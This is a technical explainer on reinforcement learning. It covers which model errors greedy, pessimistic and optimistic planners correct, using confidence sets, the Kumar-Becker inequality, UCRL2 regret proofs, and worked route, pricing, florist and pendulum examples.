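# Which model errors optimistic exploration corrects, and which it leaves in place

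## What does it mean for a learner to allow for its own errors?

Optimistic exploration is a rule for choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The program keeps every model of its environment that its experience has not ruled out, then acts as if the model that allows the most reward were true. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies the rule on the grounds that either this model is right and the program earns a large reward, or it is wrong and the program soon discovers this and discards it.

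The idea dates back at least to R-Max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz from the early 2000s, and it comes with strong mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees depend on the true account being among those the program has kept. If the program has wrongly discarded it, the program may never try a good option and so never collect the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

### Planning on a learned model

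At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats it as the basic setting for defining and studying world models. For example, when a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, the state is the pendulum's angle and speed, the action is the motor's torque, and the reward arrives when the pendulum stands up. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns over one attempt.

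A world model, learned or built, predicts what happens after each action. A planner searches the world model for the course of action with the highest predicted value. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) describes a loop that uses both. The learner starts with no data. In each round it chooses a policy using the current model, resets the system to its starting state, runs the policy for N steps in the real environment, records the N transitions, and refits the model.

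This learner gets evidence only about the parts of the environment that its own policies reached, so its planning rule determines both how much reward it earns now and which of its errors it will have data about later.

Researchers score such a learner by its regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner is still losing reward because of some mistake it has not fixed.

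### The confidence set and calibration

A learner can only find models in its model class, which is the set of models it can represent. The model that fits the data best is its best estimate, μ, but others usually fit almost as well. The confidence set contains every model in the class that the learner's data and assumptions don't rule out.

Zhang (2022), in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, builds the set of models the same way as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). The set is centred on the least-squares estimate, the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. The learner keeps each model whose predictions lie within a radius √β of that estimate's predictions, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences at the states and actions already visited. Two models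 that agree at those points can therefore both stay in the set even if they disagree widely elsewhere. The width of the set at a given state and action is the largest disagreement there between any two members.

Width shrinks where the learner has gathered data. It can also shrink elsewhere if the model class links predictions in different places. In a linear model, according to *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), trying one action narrows the set at every other action whose feature vector (its numerical description) is not at right angles to the first action's.

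Curi and colleagues instead draw a band around the best estimate. Let σ(s,a) measure how unsure the model is about a state and action, for instance through the spread of predictions across an ensemble of separately trained neural networks. The set then holds every model whose prediction at each s and a lies within βσ(s,a) of μ(s,a), where β is a scaling factor. The radius at that point is βσ(s,a), and for a single predicted quantity the width is twice the radius. Calibration is the requirement that the true dynamics f lie inside the band:

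|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ βσ(s,a) for all s and a.

Curi and colleagues require this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds together, which is much stronger than the everyday meaning of "calibrated". A weather forecaster counts as calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance, even if she overestimates the chance of thunderstorms and makes up for it by underestimating the chance of drizzle. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists conformal prediction intervals among the methods for attaching uncertainty to a world model. These also guarantee coverage only on average, and only for data whose order carries no information. The guarantees for optimism require the inequality at each separate state and action, because a model that is confidently wrong in one small region is enough to hide the best option.

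Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, call the assumption very common and crucial for exploration, since without it a model's uncertainty does not provably guide the learner. Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that work well with little data, provably satisfy it when the true dynamics meet a regularity condition that the designer fixes beforehand. Neural networks are not calibrated in general, as Curi and colleagues state, but a designer can recalibrate them.

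### Three planners, one set

Write J(f,π) for the value that policy π would have if model f were true. The planning rules differ only in the f they use:

- Greedy planning picks the policy with the highest J(μ,π), the value under the best estimate.
- Optimistic planning picks the policy with the highest J(f,π) that any f in the set allows.
- Pessimistic planning finds the lowest J(f,π) in the set for each policy, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best.

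Ganguly and colleagues take the optimistic and the pessimistic estimate from the same band of models. They write each model as μ + βση, where η is a function with values between −1 and 1. Choosing η to maximise the value gives the optimistic estimate, and minimising it gives the pessimistic one. Setting η to 0 everywhere leaves only the best estimate, μ. Some planners average over all plausible models instead of using a single estimate. Averaging adds no bonus for uncertainty, and Curi and colleagues class these planners as greedy too.

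Simple exploration methods dominate in practice. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the fact that searching over policies and models together often takes too much computation. Its method plans with the best estimate and adds a reward bonus proportional to σ; without the bonus, it is greedy. Designers typically use pessimism where trials are costly or impossible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) cites work on learning from fixed datasets and on transferring policies from simulators to the real world. A designer can also combine optimism and pessimism. COPlanner, one of the systems covered in *Towards Safe World Models*, penalises uncertainty in its imagined futures and explores optimistically in the real environment.

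For a one-off choice among options, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use one formula for the optimistic, pessimistic and greedy rules. The learner scores each option by its average reward so far plus α/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that option. A positive α makes the learner optimistic, a negative α pessimistic, and zero greedy. If n is the same for every option, so is the added term, and all three rules choose the same option.

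They also prove that when the dataset is fixed and the learner makes one final choice based on it, greedy, optimistic and pessimistic scoring all come within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable worst-case regret. The case for optimism must therefore rest on the data an optimistic learner collects, rather than on generally better use of data it already has.

### Two routes

Suppose a learner chooses each day between two routes. Route A always gives a reward of 0.5. Route B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8. The learner knows A's reward, but knows only that B's lies between 0 and 1. Each trip on A adds 0.3 to the learner's regret and gives no information about B. The confidence set here is an interval of possible averages for B.

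On the first day the learner tries B and the trip fails, which happens one time in five. Its best estimate for B is now 0. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on how much that single failure can count. In the form that *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) uses, the sum of n rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by a or more with probability at most exp(−2a²/n), and the same bound holds for falling short. Put a = nr, so that r is the error in the average. The two bounds together come to 2exp(−2nr²). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives the radius:

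r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and after one trip r = √(ln 40 / 2) = 1.358. The interval around the estimate of 0 runs from −1.358 to 1.358. The learner trims the interval to [0, 1] because the average can't fall outside that range, so one failed trip rules out no possible average.

The greedy planner nevertheless compares 0 with 0.5 and chooses A. A yields 0.5 and the estimate for B stays at 0, so the planner chooses A every day after that. The optimistic planner compares B's upper bound of 1 with 0.5 and returns to B. It tries B at least eight times whatever the results, because the radius alone is still 0.513 after seven trips. Eight failures in a row would lower the upper bound to 0.480, but the chance of that is about 1 in 390,000.

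The pessimistic planner chooses A because B's lower bound is 0. It would have made the same choice after a success. B's lower bound would pass 0.5 only after eight straight successes, and that data would have to come from elsewhere because the planner keeps choosing A.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies nearly this problem, with two options that pay 0 or 1 at unknown rates and a stream of choosers who all see the full record. Its interval has radius √(η/n), which matches the one above at η = 1.844. The paper proves that pessimists abandon the better option about as readily as greedy choosers do. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) also describes the greedy trap but still recommends the greedy rule for many problems, arguing that when there are plenty of near-best options and the horizon is short, losing some of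 them matters little.

The 95% figure applies to one fixed number of trips. A learner that recomputes the interval every day needs a somewhat larger radius for the same coverage across all days together, and UCB1, the standard optimistic algorithm for such choices, lets η grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The interval also describes only B's average, so even a learner that knew the 0.8 exactly could not predict the outcome of tomorrow's trip. This remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the confidence set describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge.

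### Two questions about the same mistake

The learner's estimate for B is off by 0.8. An error in the best estimate is admitted if the truth still lies inside the confidence set. It is excluded if the truth lies outside the set, in which case the learner is confident in its mistake. An error can also be over-valuing, which makes an option look better than it is, or under-valuing, which makes it look worse. Both admitted and excluded errors can go in either direction. The two-route example yields all four combinations if the learner may use a radius of 0.3 that its data do not justify, and if B may be a bad route as well as a good one.

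| After one trip on B | Admitted (radius 1.358) | Excluded (radius 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Under-valuing: true average 0.8, trip fails, estimate 0 | Interval [0, 1] | Interval [0, 0.3] |
| Over-valuing: true average 0.2, trip succeeds, estimate 1 | Interval [0, 1] | Interval [0.7, 1] |

In longer tasks, it is harder to determine whether a model error leads the learner to overvalue or undervalue a policy. Calibration concerns predicted next states, while over- and undervaluing concern total reward. The same error about where a car will be in one second can raise the predicted total reward of one policy and lower that of another.

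Research on classifiers uses a similar pair of terms. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns", such as when a model confidently labels a photograph of a white dog as a cat. Active learning requests new labels where a model is least sure, so it can find the low-confidence errors but not the high-confidence ones.

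The simplest cause of an excluded error is misspecification, where no model in the class matches the true environment. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way for physics and also describes a subtler cause, in which scientists know about an uncertainty but misjudge its size. For example, astronomers estimate the distances of many galaxies from their colours and check the method against a smaller sample with precise distances. If that sample has too many bright, nearby galaxies, the calibration is biased, and astronomers may not notice.

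Neural networks can go wrong like this even when they are able to represent the true function. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, fitted an ensemble of networks to an artificial curve that is hard to learn on its left side and has almost no noise there. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions during training, kept the networks from recovering the curve in that region. Their predictions still agreed with one another, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the error was counted as noise in the data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that such estimates fail globally but can be trusted locally wherever the model is epistemically calibrated. This is a partial answer, because a designer still needs to know where the model is calibrated.

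A learner that collects its own data can find errors in its model only by acting and observing the results, and its planner determines where it acts. The choice of planner therefore affects which errors the learner gets the data to correct.

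## Which errors survive when a greedy planner chooses its own data?

Control engineers faced this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. A controller for a machine with unknown dynamics has to keep the machine running well while also disturbing it enough to reveal how it responds. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, trace this point to Feldbaum, who described it in 1960 as "dual control". As the controller settles on one way of acting, it stops gathering evidence about the others.

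The simplest controller plans greedily and ignores how its actions affect what it learns, an approach that engineers call certainty equivalence. Mandl (1974) analysed it for systems with finitely many states and found a condition under which it works.

### Mandl's condition

Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for a learner that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the model under which the observed history was most probable. Let θ be a model in the class, and let θ(x,·,u) be the probabilities it assigns to the possible next states after action u in state x. The condition is:

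θ ≠ θ′ implies θ(x,·,u) ≠ θ′(x,·,u) for every state x and every action u.

If any two models in the class make different predictions about every action in every state, the learner gets evidence against the wrong models whatever it does. Its estimates then converge to the truth, and its average reward converges to the best achievable.

This condition is demanding. In the earlier choice between two routes, A always gives a reward of 0.5. Suppose the class has just two models, one in which B gives a reward of 1 on 80% of trips and one in which it does so on 10%. Both models make the same prediction about A, so a trip on A can't show which is correct, and the condition fails. Mete and colleagues point out that it fails for the two-armed bandit (the standard name for a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs) and for any problem in which exploring conflicts with collecting reward.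 Mandl's theorem therefore mainly covers problems that don't need an exploration rule.

### Right about its own actions

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, dropped the condition. Their learner has a finite list of models, each paired in advance with a policy, and at every step it follows the policy paired with the most likely model. They proved that the estimate still converges, though not necessarily to the truth. Write θ(x,y,u) for the probability that action u moves the system from x to y, and p(x,y,u) for the true probability. Let θ∞ be the model the learner ends up with and π∞ the policy paired with it. Then:

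θ∞(x,y,π∞(x)) = p(x,y,π∞(x)) for all states x and y.

The limiting model is right about the actions that the limiting policy takes, but the equation doesn't cover any others. Engineers call this closed-loop identification, because the learner identifies the system only as it behaves under this particular controller. Hung and colleagues note that the result needs an irreducibility assumption, roughly that the system can get from any state to any other. Without it, the learner could end up in one part of the state space and be right only there.

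The greedy learner that gave up on route B after one failed trip ends with a model that is exactly right about A and badly wrong about B. It had two candidate models, one giving B its true success rate of 80% and the other giving it 10%. A failed trip has probability 0.2 under the 80% model and 0.9 under the 10% model, so the learner adopts the 10% model.

In the opposite case, B pays on only 10% of trips, but the first trip happens to succeed. The learner adopts the 80% model and keeps driving B. Two failures are then enough to make it switch to the 10% model, since a success followed by two failures has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 under the 80% model and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 under the 10% model. The learner will probably correct this overestimate within a few days, but it never corrects the underestimate.

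### The Kumar-Becker inequality

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, showed that this asymmetry is general. Let J(θ,π) now stand for the average reward per step that policy π would earn over an unlimited run if model θ were true, and let J⋆(θ) be the highest such average that any policy could earn under θ. For a greedy learner that has settled down:

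J⋆(θ∞) = J(θ∞,π∞) = J(p,π∞) ≤ J⋆(p).

The first equality holds because a greedy planner chooses π∞ as the best policy under the model θ∞. Borkar and Varaiya allowed any policy to go with a model, but this step needs the optimal one. The second equality comes from closed-loop identification. Under π∞, the learned model and the real environment have the same transition probabilities, and the learner knows the reward for each state and action, so the average reward is also the same. The last step is true by definition, since no policy can have a higher average reward in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

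Together, the steps show that the learner's final model never overestimates how much reward is available, but may underestimate it. In the two-route example, the chain is 0.5 = 0.5 = 0.5 ≤ 0.8. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) describes this as an inherent bias towards models with smaller optimal rewards. To counter it, Kumar and Becker biased the estimate towards models with larger optimal rewards, an early form of optimism.

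The planner chooses π∞ because it has the highest predicted value, so for any other policy π, J(θ∞,π) is at most J(θ∞,π∞), which equals the true value J(p,π∞). Any policy that is actually better than π∞ has a true value above J(p,π∞), so the model underestimates it.

The model can also keep over-valuing a policy π, but only if π's predicted value is no higher than what the learner already earns. The true value of π is lower still, so π is worse than the current policy and the planner loses nothing by misjudging it. But the error remains in the model and could mislead a planner that later uses the same model for a different goal. This is a concern for models that designers reuse to check safety.

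Transient over-valuing errors still reduce the learner's reward. The inequality describes where the learner ends up, but it doesn't limit how long the learner takes to get there or how much reward it loses on the way.

### Why the learner gets no warning

The usual tests of the model would not catch this mistake. The predicted average reward would match the reward earned in the long run because of the second equality. The model would also pass a test on held-out recent data, because those data come from π∞, about which the model is exact. Collecting ten times as much data under the same policy would only produce more agreement.

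The learner could detect the mistake by checking how strong its evidence is about the actions it has stopped taking. In the two-route example, a single failed trip favoured the 10% model by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Those odds stay the same however many times the learner drives A. A reasonable confidence set would still contain the true model, and so allow for the error, but a greedy planner never uses the set.

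### Sellers who stop learning

Economists found the same failure in pricing, where they call it incomplete learning. A seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price can learn only from the prices they charge. Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao (2012) review the main results in *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty*. Rothschild (1974) found that a seller who chooses from a finite list of prices is not guaranteed to eventually find the best one.

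Rothschild's seller is not greedy, because it follows the policy with the highest expected discounted revenue over an infinite horizon, which already accounts for the value of information. But future revenue counts for less than present revenue, so at some point another experiment is no longer worth the revenue it gives up, and the seller may settle on the wrong price. Incomplete learning can therefore be rational, in the sense that the policy is optimal on average over all the markets that might have existed. As Tehrani and colleagues point out, however, a seller faces only one of those markets.

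McLennan (1984) showed that the problem remains even when the seller can charge any price in a range. In his model, the seller knows that one of two demand curves is true. Harrison and colleagues later studied a greedy seller in the same setting, who always charges the price with the highest expected revenue under current beliefs. This seller can get stuck at an uninformative price, where both demand curves give the same chance of a sale.

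For example, suppose half of customers would buy at $5 under either curve. Under the flat curve, the chance of a sale falls by 5 percentage points for each extra dollar, and under the steep curve by 15. A seller who considers the curves equally likely plans with the average slope, 10 points per dollar, and expected revenue per customer is then highest at exactly $5. Half the customers buy, as expected under either curve, so the seller's beliefs don't change and the price stays at $5.

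If the flat curve is correct, the best price is $7.50, which would bring in $2.81 per customer instead of $2.50, but the seller expects only $1.88 at that price. The seller also overestimates revenue at low prices, expecting $2.40 per customer at $4 when the true figure is $2.20. Because $2.40 is still less than $2.50, this error doesn't affect which price the seller chooses.

Harrison and colleagues' fix was to forbid prices at which the two curves are nearly equal. If the chances of a sale under the two curves differ by more than some fixed amount at every allowed price, the seller's beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast. Tehrani and colleagues show that a greedy rule can also succeed. Their seller charges the best price for whichever curve the sales record makes more likely, and the total regret stays bounded however long the selling goes on. The proof assumes that the two curves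 differ at the best price for each curve. This is Mandl's condition applied only to the prices the seller would ever charge, which makes it much easier to meet.

It is less clear whether real sellers meet this condition. Wang, Nascimento and Powell (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets*, report that freight brokers rarely experiment with prices and tend to follow familiar patterns. They warn that a model fitted to data with so little variation can recommend a price far from optimal.

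### A florist that never advertises

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures the cost of such a trap by simulating an online florist that sells bouquets at $50 and glass vases at $20. Each season has 20 periods and starts with 15 bouquets, which the florist can't restock. In every period the florist chooses a discount for buying the two items together and a bid of up to $15 per click for search advertising. At most one shopper clicks in each period. Without a bid, the chance of a click is 0.3, from unpaid search results, and higher bids raise it towards 1. The florist knows these two limits but doesn't know how quickly the chance rises with the bid.

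Every candidate click curve starts at 0.3 for a bid of zero. The outcome of a period without a bid is therefore equally probable under all of them, and Mohammadi proves that a florist who never bids never changes its beliefs about paid clicks. Mandl's condition fails at a single action, bidding zero, which is the action a pessimistic florist prefers.

In the experiment that tests the trap, clicks were cheap and a fully informed florist would have earned $825.90 a season. The learner began with 98% of its belief on a curve so unresponsive that bidding looked unprofitable, and the other 2% on responsive curves, including the true one. The greedy learner, which planned on the average of all the candidate curves, never placed a bid in any of 200 runs of 1,000 seasons each. It earned $464.90 a season less than the informed florist would have, a shortfall of about 56%. Unpaid visitors kept arriving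 at the rate it expected.

Two other learners escaped by drawing one candidate market at random, in proportion to their current belief in it, and acting as if it were true. One draws at the start of each season. It has a 2% chance of drawing a responsive curve each time, so its expected wait before its first bid is 50 seasons. In the simulation it waited 50.9. The other draws in each of a season's 20 periods, so its chance per season is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third, and its expected wait is 3.0 seasons. It waited 2.9. Over the 1,000 seasons, the first lost $23,210 in total, the second $2,004, and the greedy learner roughly $465,000.

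Mohammadi chose the pessimistic starting belief to produce the trap, and without it the greedy learner can do very well. When it started with equal belief in every candidate and faced a strong market, it lost $11.40 over 500 seasons, less than half the $25.40 lost by the learner that draws every period. Bidding was already the best choice under the average model, so the greedy learner kept bidding, and the resulting clicks kept correcting the model. Averaged over all the candidate markets, however, the greedy learner lost more than the other learner, $74.00 compared with $33.60.

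Occasional random actions also got a learner out of the trap, at a total loss of $2,552. In the strong market, where the learner had little left to discover, they cost $722.

The simulation uses no retailer's records, and it overstates the cost of bidding by charging the florist for unpaid clicks as well as paid ones, so its dollar figures aren't reliable estimates for real shops. The result about zero bids is more reliable, because it depends only on the fact that advertising data exist only when someone advertises. A simulation can't show how often real sellers start out pessimistic enough to get stuck.

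### When no model in the class is true

The Kumar-Becker inequality requires a model class that contains the true environment. Borkar and Varaiya briefly discuss the case where it doesn't. The second equality can then fail, because there may be no model in the class that correctly predicts even the results of the learner's own actions.

Suppose B gives a reward on 45% of trips, while the model class still contains only the rates 80% and 10%. Neither model is correct, but on average each further trip on B favours the 80% model, as it would for any true rate above about 42%. A learner whose first trip succeeded may then keep taking B forever, expecting 0.8 per trip and getting 0.45, when A would give 0.5. The learner continues to overvalue the option it keeps choosing, although anyone who compares predicted with actual rewards can detect this error.

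Misspecification can also create under-valuing errors in learners that do explore. In another of Mohammadi's experiments, some shoppers put off buying the bundle when the discount fell below its recent level. The learner's models included no such shoppers, so it treated each delay as a lost sale and inferred that demand was weak. Mohammadi varied the shoppers' patience, the weight they put on a purchase one period later. In a weak market, after 300 seasons, the learner that draws once per season assigned 100% probability to the true demand when patience was 0.3 or less. That probability was 33% at a patience of 0.9 and zero at 0.99.

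More sampling didn't help, since the extra data contained the same mistake. Holding the discount constant within each season helped because it gave shoppers no reason to wait. A seller can also look for the missing behaviour directly. Shoppers who waited come back without a new click, so bundle sales without clicks rise after the discount falls.

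## How does optimism correct the errors its set admits?

Once a greedy learner has converged, its estimate of the available reward can be too low but not too high. Kumar and Becker countered this underestimation with reward-biased maximum likelihood, which scores each model on both its fit to the data and the reward its best policy would earn.

### Reward-biased estimation

Let L(θ) be the likelihood of the learner's history under model θ, and J⋆(θ), as before, the best average reward possible under θ. In the notation of Mete and colleagues, the learner at time t plans on the θ that maximises

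f(J⋆(θ))^α(t) × L(θ),

where f is any strictly increasing function and α(t) sets the strength of the bias. The method works if α(t) grows without limit but more slowly than t.

In the two-route example with f(J) = J and α(t) = ln t, suppose the learner's first trip on B has failed, which favours the 10% model over the 80% model by 4.5 to 1. The best average reward is 0.8 under the 80% model and 0.5 under the 10% model, where the best plan is to drive A. The bias therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by 1.6 to the power ln t. This factor passes 4.5 on day 25, and the learner goes back to B. If this trip succeeds, the 80% model has the higher likelihood even without the bias, since one failure and one success have probability 0.16 under it and 0.09 under the 10% model.

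If B is a bad route and every trip on it fails, the learner returns to it on day 25, day 603, and about day 14,800.

The bias α(t) must keep growing, or it might never overcome the odds of 4.5 to 1, which trips on A leave unchanged. It must also grow more slowly than t, because trips on B add evidence at a steady average rate and a bias that grew as fast as t could outweigh that evidence forever.

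The odds against the true model, by contrast, stay bounded. The probability that a given wrong model ever becomes 100 times as likely as the true one is at most 1%. An ever-growing bias eventually outweighs such odds, so the learner cannot settle on a model whose best reward is below the true best, J⋆(p). Because the bias grows more slowly than the evidence, the final model θ∞ is still right about the actions that the final policy π∞ takes. Together these facts give

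J⋆(p) ≤ J⋆(θ∞) = J(θ∞,π∞) = J(p,π∞) ≤ J⋆(p).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal and π∞ earns the best achievable average reward.

This describes only the long run. Mete and colleagues added a bound on regret over T steps that grows with the logarithm of T. Their formula for α(t) uses the smallest non-zero transition probability and the gap in reward between the best and second-best policies. A learner would rarely know that gap in advance. The bound also contains one over the square of the gap, so it is weak when the best two policies earn nearly the same reward.

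### The proof with a confidence set

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used an explicit confidence set in place of a bias, and their algorithm, UCRL2, plans optimistically on that set. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give a compact proof for a simpler version, in which the learner plays K episodes of H steps each, all starting from the same state. There are S states and A actions, and the learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1.

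The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of an episode, and how often each next state followed. After n such visits, it keeps only models whose next-state probabilities are within a distance β(n) of the observed frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences and

β(n) = 4√(S ln(SAHK/δ) / n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model p stays in the set throughout all K episodes.

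Let p⁺ be the most favourable model in the set and π⁺ the best policy under it. If p is in the set, the planner has also considered p together with the truly best policy π⋆, and its chosen pair must have at least as high a value:

J(p⁺,π⁺) ≥ J(p,π⋆).

The next step subtracts J(p,π⁺), the reward that the learner's policy really earns on average, from both sides:

J(p,π⋆) − J(p,π⁺) ≤ J(p⁺,π⁺) − J(p,π⁺).

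The left side is the regret for the episode, and the right side is the reward the model predicted for the plan minus the reward the plan earns. The best policy π⋆ doesn't appear on the right, so the learner can bound its regret without having tried π⋆. The regret is zero if the plan earns the predicted reward, and any shortfall is evidence of an error in the model.

A result called the simulation lemma locates that error. Let V⁺(s′) be the reward that p⁺ predicts from the next state s′ to the end of the episode. Then

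J(p⁺,π⁺) − J(p,π⁺) = the expected sum, over the H steps, of Σ [p⁺(s′) − p(s′)] V⁺(s′),

where Σ runs over the possible next states s′, and both probabilities are for the state and action at that step. The expectation is over the states and actions that π⁺ reaches in the real environment. The shortfall therefore equals the model's error along the path actually taken, and errors elsewhere contribute nothing. To prove the lemma, Belomestny and colleagues compare predicted and true value one step at a time and add up the differences.

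Both p and p⁺ lie within β(n) of the observed frequencies, so they are at most 2β(n) apart. No predicted reward can exceed H, so each step adds at most 2Hβ(n) to the shortfall. The shortfall can be large only where the set is still wide, and running the policy there adds visits that narrow it.

It remains to add up the 1/√n terms. For any n, 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. The sum is 18.6 for 100 visits and 198.5 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many visits raise it only about elevenfold. The learner makes KH visits in all, spread over HSA combinations of step, state and action. The bound is largest when the visits are evenly spread, which gives a total of at most 2H√(SAK). (Belomestny and colleagues drop the factor of 2 in their last line, which doesn't affect the rate.) Multiplying by the remaining factors gives

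regret ≤ 16H²S√(AK ln(SAHK/δ)),

plus a term for chance differences between expected and actual visits, which also grows no faster than √K up to logarithms. With H fixed, the number of steps T = KH is proportional to K, so the regret is of order √T apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as much experience.

UCRL2 works without restarts, so its regret bound uses the diameter D in place of the episode length. Jaksch and colleagues define D as the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the trip. They prove regret of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms, and show that no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(DSAT). UCRL2 replans whenever the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, so the number of replannings grows only with the logarithm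 of T, according to *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019).

These bounds guarantee a rate of learning but are of little use for predicting losses in a short run. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives UCRL2's bound on the average loss per step over T steps as 34DS√(A ln(T/δ)/T). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than 1 per step. Yet for a small problem with 10 states (S), 2 actions (A), a diameter (D) of 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above 1 until about 125 million steps.

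Later algorithms narrowed the gap between proven regret bounds and the best possible regret. UCRL3, from *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses tighter confidence bounds and clearly outperformed UCRL2's variants in simulation. UCBVI avoids searching over models by planning with its best estimate of the model and adding a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the reward. Belomestny and colleagues report that UCBVI with a refined bonus matches the best possible regret for episodic problems up to logarithmic factors.

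### How many visits an error takes

In the two-route example, the 95% radius for one route after n trips is 1.358/√n, which falls to 0.1 after about 185 trips. Resolving an error of 0.05 takes about 738 trips, four times as many.

Suppose B's true average is 0.4, and the learner's estimate is also 0.4. Route A gives 0.5, so each trip on B loses 0.1 on average. The optimistic learner keeps taking B until the upper bound, 0.4 + 1.358/√n, falls below 0.5, which takes 185 trips and loses 18.5 in total. If B's average and the estimate were 0.2 instead, it would take 21 trips and lose 6.3. The total loss is larger when the gap between the routes is smaller, even though each trip loses less, because the number of trips needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

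Over a fixed number of days T, the learner loses the most when the gap is 1.358/√T, just too small for it to resolve. It then loses this amount every day, for a total of 1.358√T. Over 10,000 days, the gap is about 0.014 and the total loss is about 136. A radius valid for all days together would be somewhat larger, and so would these figures.

### Errors that optimism leaves alone

When B's average is 0.2, the learner stops trying B after 21 trips, because its upper bound on B's average is then 0.496, below A's 0.5. Its estimate could still be off by about 0.3, and any error stays because the learner has no reason to try B again.

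Similarly, in longer tasks, a planner does not try a policy if even the most favourable model in the set gives it a lower value than the current plan. Regions of the state space can therefore remain poorly known because no sufficiently promising plan passes through them. The remaining errors may overvalue or undervalue policies, but none concerns a policy better than the current one, as long as the set contains the true model and the current plan earns its predicted value. A greedy learner may leave errors about better policies uncorrected.

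Reward-biased estimation leaves similar errors uncorrected. Suppose B gives a reward on 10% of trips, and the candidate models put its rate at 10% and 30%. The best reward is 0.5 under both models, so the bias favours neither, and the learner drives A whichever model it adopts. It follows the best policy from the start but may keep the wrong model permanently.

Some optimistic learners keep returning to inferior options, but less and less often. Mete and colleagues show that the learner ranks a suboptimal policy below the best one once it has visited each of that policy's states and actions enough times. The required number of visits grows with the logarithm of time, so it only about doubles between a thousand steps and a million.

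These gaps don't reduce reward on the task the learner was exploring for. But if route A closed, the learner would have to decide about B from 21 trips.

### A pendulum that greedy planning leaves hanging

Searching the whole confidence set is usually intractable for a robot with continuous movements. In 2020, Curi and colleagues proposed a practical substitute called H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning).

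H-UCRL treats η, the function that picks one model μ + βση from the band, as an extra set of controls. When planning for a pendulum, the planner chooses the motor's torque and an imaginary control that can shift the predicted next state anywhere within the band. An ordinary greedy planner can solve this enlarged problem. The learner sends only the torque to the real motor. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the imaginary control can shift the prediction less, so an optimistic plan has to rely increasingly on what the real motor can do.

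Curi and colleagues prove a regret bound for any calibrated model, but their proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes covers only Gaussian processes. The bound also contains factors raised to the power of the episode length, so it becomes very large for long tasks.

Their main test was a pendulum that earns a reward only near the upright position and is penalized for using the motor. Doing nothing earns zero, and small movements earn a negative reward. They compared H-UCRL with greedy planning and with Thompson sampling, the rule the florist followed in drawing one candidate market per season. With no penalty, all three learned to swing the pendulum up, because random movement was enough to discover the reward. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy planner succeeded only sometimes. At 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. The greedy planner left the pendulum hanging because,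 under its averaged model, the expected reward from swinging up didn't outweigh the motor penalty. This happened whether the model was a Gaussian process or either of two kinds of neural-network ensemble.

The greedy planner's best estimate undervalued the swing-up. This was an admitted error, because the band still contained models in which the swing-up was worthwhile. H-UCRL acted on those models and so collected the data that the greedy planner lacked.

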